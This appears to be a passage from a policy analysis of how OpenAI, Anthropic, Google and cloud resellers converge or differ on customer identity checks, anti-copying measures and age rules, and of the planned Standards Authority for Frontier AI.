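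Other differences have persisted or grown. OpenAI has let people use ChatGPT without an account since 2024 and built a separate version for teenagers in 2026. Anthropic still required adults to sign in when sources last described its rules. The evidence therefore supports a narrow convergence, between two companies and mostly on security work and copying.

### What cloud platforms check

A company that resells another developer's model can apply its own rules, which sometimes contradict the developer's. When OpenAI blocked API traffic from China in July 2024, Microsoft said that its service hadn't changed. Eligible business customers in China could still use OpenAI's models through Azure, from data centers outside the country.

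Microsoft had a reasonable case for the difference. It had contracts with those businesses and had decided that they were eligible, while OpenAI was dealing with many developers who had hidden their location. But the exception also shows that a country list applies to only one of the routes to the model.

The two companies also handled GPT-5 differently in August 2025. OpenAI let unverified organizations use the model but not stream its answers. Microsoft required Azure customers to register for the full model and decided which of them qualified, but it offered the smaller versions without registration. Microsoft's rule was stricter for newcomers, though a large company with an existing contract may have found it easier to satisfy than a request for an employee's passport.

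Amazon's Bedrock service, which sells access to models from many developers, instead asked first-time Claude customers in late 2025 for their company's name, website and industry, who would use their product, and what they planned to do with the model. This resembles OpenAI's old reviews of GPT-3 applications more than its ID checks. Amazon and Anthropic learn the intended use, but someone with a plausible website could invent the answers.

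Cloud companies have some advantages in screening customers. They may have years of billing records for a customer and can see how it uses their other services. But they earn money from every request, and a customer they turn away may take the rest of its business elsewhere.

The developer sees less of the traffic, which makes it harder to spot copiers who spread their requests over several platforms. Anthropic's ownership rule is also harder to apply through a reseller, because the cloud company signs the contract and would have to investigate the customer's shareholders. OpenAI's warning in April that it might limit its most permissive models on other companies' platforms was a sensible response, although such limits would cause difficulties for customers whose security rules require a particular cloud.

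### Shared attackers and stronger models

A good explanation for the convergence has to fit both the dates and the companies that haven't acted. For model copying, the theory that the companies face the same attackers fits the dates well, since OpenAI and Anthropic made their accusations 11 days apart. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the two companies and Google were exchanging information through the Frontier Model Forum. Companies that see the same evidence are likely to choose similar defenses.

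This explanation works less well for identity checks. OpenAI introduced them a year before Anthropic, although both companies' models were attractive to copiers and criminals during that year. Google faced the same copiers, yet Chinese developers reportedly found Gemini the easier target in December 2026. Shared attackers give every company a reason to act, but they don't determine how much each company will inconvenience its customers.

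The models' growing abilities better explain the security programs. OpenAI and Anthropic each began restricting access when they had a new model with unusually strong security skills. This explanation also fits OpenAI's decision to give away gpt-oss while restricting stronger models. It fits Mistral too, if the company's downloadable models are less dangerous than the ones OpenAI and Anthropic restrict.

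Stronger models don't seem to be the whole explanation, because the checks don't follow dangerous capabilities closely enough. OpenAI also put its image generator and the streaming of answers behind an ID check, though neither gives a customer new hacking or biology skills. Anthropic's checks on flagged accounts don't depend on which model the person uses.

### Vendors, law and government pressure

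OpenAI and Anthropic both use Persona, which helps explain why they ask for nearly the same documents and reject the same kinds of copies. Buying a finished product is also much cheaper than building one, which makes it easier for a second company to follow the first. Forrester placed OpenAI's check in a wider trend that included age checks for gambling and adult sites and customer checks under anti-money-laundering rules, and vendors had already built much of what an AI company needed.

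Persona, the companies' shared vendor, mostly influences the form of the identity check. Sharing a vendor can't explain why Anthropic started checking in April 2026 rather than a year earlier, or whom it checks. The companies also differ on things they decide for themselves, such as whether to allow several attempts.

Law best explains identity checks in China, where providers have had to verify users since 2023. It also partly explains the move toward age checks, especially in Italy. The lawsuits against OpenAI gave the company a strong reason to separate teenagers from adults, though no statute required it.

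The timing is evidence against law as the reason for American ID checks. OpenAI announced its developer check three months after President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind a proposed rule requiring cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. If companies had mainly been preparing for that rule, the revocation should have made them less interested in ID checks.

Direct government pressure has had clearer effects. For a few days in June 2026, only government-approved organizations could use Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The similarity ended when the restrictions did, so it is weak evidence of what the companies would choose for themselves.

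### Imitation, displacement and money

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has a theory that responsible practices spread between AI companies through a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a practice, the practice attracts job candidates and sometimes customers, and rivals copy it to compete. He describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice had made them choose Anthropic. Almost every time, he writes, those companies became much more interested in the practice after a few candidates had told them.

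This may well work for safety research, but it fits ID checks badly, since few customers choose a chatbot for its ID checks. Anthropic more plausibly imitated OpenAI because following was less risky than going first. The first company to introduce an unpopular check risks losing customers to rivals that don't have one. Once OpenAI had taken that risk and kept growing, Anthropic could expect to lose fewer customers by following. The 12-month delay and the choice of the same vendor are consistent with this, but they are also consistent with Anthropic acting on its own fraud problem and picking a well-known supplier.

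OpenAI has had 15 months to copy the ownership rule and apparently hasn't, which is evidence against the idea that the companies are imitating each other. The February accusations also came too close together for one company to have designed its response after seeing the other's.

Displacement, in which abusers move to companies with weaker controls, could push companies toward similar controls even if none of them wanted to copy another. Suppose an abuser doesn't mind which of three models to use, and a working account costs $50 at two companies and $5 at the third. If stronger controls raise the price at the first two companies to $100, the abuser still pays $5, and the third company may get more abuse. If the third company's controls raise its price to $20, the abuser has to pay four times as much. The company with the weakest controls can therefore do the most to reduce abuse, and it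 has more reason to do so as abusers move to it.

The reported move from Claude and ChatGPT to Gemini fits this pattern, but nobody has published similar evidence that OpenAI's 2025 ID check drove abusers to Claude. If Google adopts checks like its rivals' during 2027, displacement will look like a stronger explanation. Displacement puts little pressure on developers of downloadable models, who don't see the abuse or pay for the computing power it uses.

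Commercial interest explains some controls better than safety does. Anthropic and Google both limited outside agents on flat-price subscriptions in 2026, when heavy use could cost the companies more than subscribers paid. OpenAI courted Anthropic's dissatisfied customers instead of immediately copying the limits, which also fits a commercial explanation. Hiding a model's reasoning protects an expensive product as well as public safety.

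Other decisions cost the companies money. Anthropic expected its ownership rule to reduce its revenue, and every ID check drives away some honest customers. A company might still accept such losses to please a government or protect its reputation, so commercial interest can explain almost any decision. That explanation is more informative when it predicts a difference between companies. OpenAI sells to a mass audience that includes teenagers, and it chose an age system that keeps users on the service when their age is uncertain. Anthropic excludes minors and was willing to lose users whose age was uncertain.

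Each of these explanations fits some controls better than others. Shared attackers explain most of the cooperation against copying, and stronger models explain the security programs. The ID checks take a similar form largely because of Persona. None of these explanations fully accounts for why Anthropic began asking for ID when it did, and only the company's internal records could show whether OpenAI's example influenced it.

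### The planned standards body

Companies could converge deliberately by agreeing on common rules, and they already had a place to discuss them. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to advance safety research and support best practices, according to Google's *Frontier Model Forum*. In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a second body with more power to test and evaluate models, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

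The idea first became public on July 14, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that oversees American brokerage firms. On September 15, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had been working together for several weeks (Kitson, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, 2026).

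The companies first wanted the government to take part. Wallstreetcn, relaying a report by The Information, said that plan failed because Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

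In late September the working group was discussing candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, some of whom it hadn't approached. It also hadn't decided whether SAFA would test models itself or leave that to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that SAFA's enforcement powers were unspecified. As of early December, the companies don't appear to have announced a launch.

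Wallstreetcn listed four tasks for SAFA: supporting outside tests before a model's release, setting rules for reporting incidents, turning the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices, and certifying auditors. Customer checks aren't among them, though the work could still involve access controls indirectly. An auditor judging whether Fable's safeguards were adequate would have to ask who could get Mythos. A rule on reporting incidents might cover a large copying campaign or the theft of a vetted customer's account. But neither the audit nor the rule would require companies to use the same ID check or refuse the same customers.

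The omission is interesting because FINRA's rules require brokers to know the essential facts about every customer. FINRA can enforce its rules because US law requires most brokerage firms to join, a federal agency supervises the organization, and a firm that FINRA expels loses much of its business. Under its founders' current plan, SAFA would start with voluntary membership and no government supervisor, so a company that disliked a strict standard on customer checks could stay out.

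Other proposals from the same months also focused on models rather than customers. On September 29, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers as internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee. The accord as reported has no rule on who may use a model, though the signatories also promised to meet regularly about standards and could take up access controls then. Amodei's five principles for legislation, published in November, deal with risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators and the pace of development, but not customer checks.

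Antitrust law is one likely reason for caution. Agreeing on which customers to turn away carries more legal risk than agreeing on how to test a model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that some coordination between companies would need government support, though he was writing about limits on AI progress. Kitson reported that a defense bill included a proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff for a limited antitrust exemption, which would let companies share data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. That could make it easier to warn a rival about a hacker's accounts. The exemption might also cover copying if lawmakers count that as espionage.

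SAFA would also start with a limited reach. Meta and many developers of open models probably wouldn't face its first round of evaluations, although they could later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worried that SAFA would become a barrier to entry that kept open-model developers from helping to write the standards. That concern would be stronger for standards on customer checks, because a rule that every developer must verify its users would be an expense for OpenAI or Google, but a developer that publishes its weights could comply only if it stopped publishing them.
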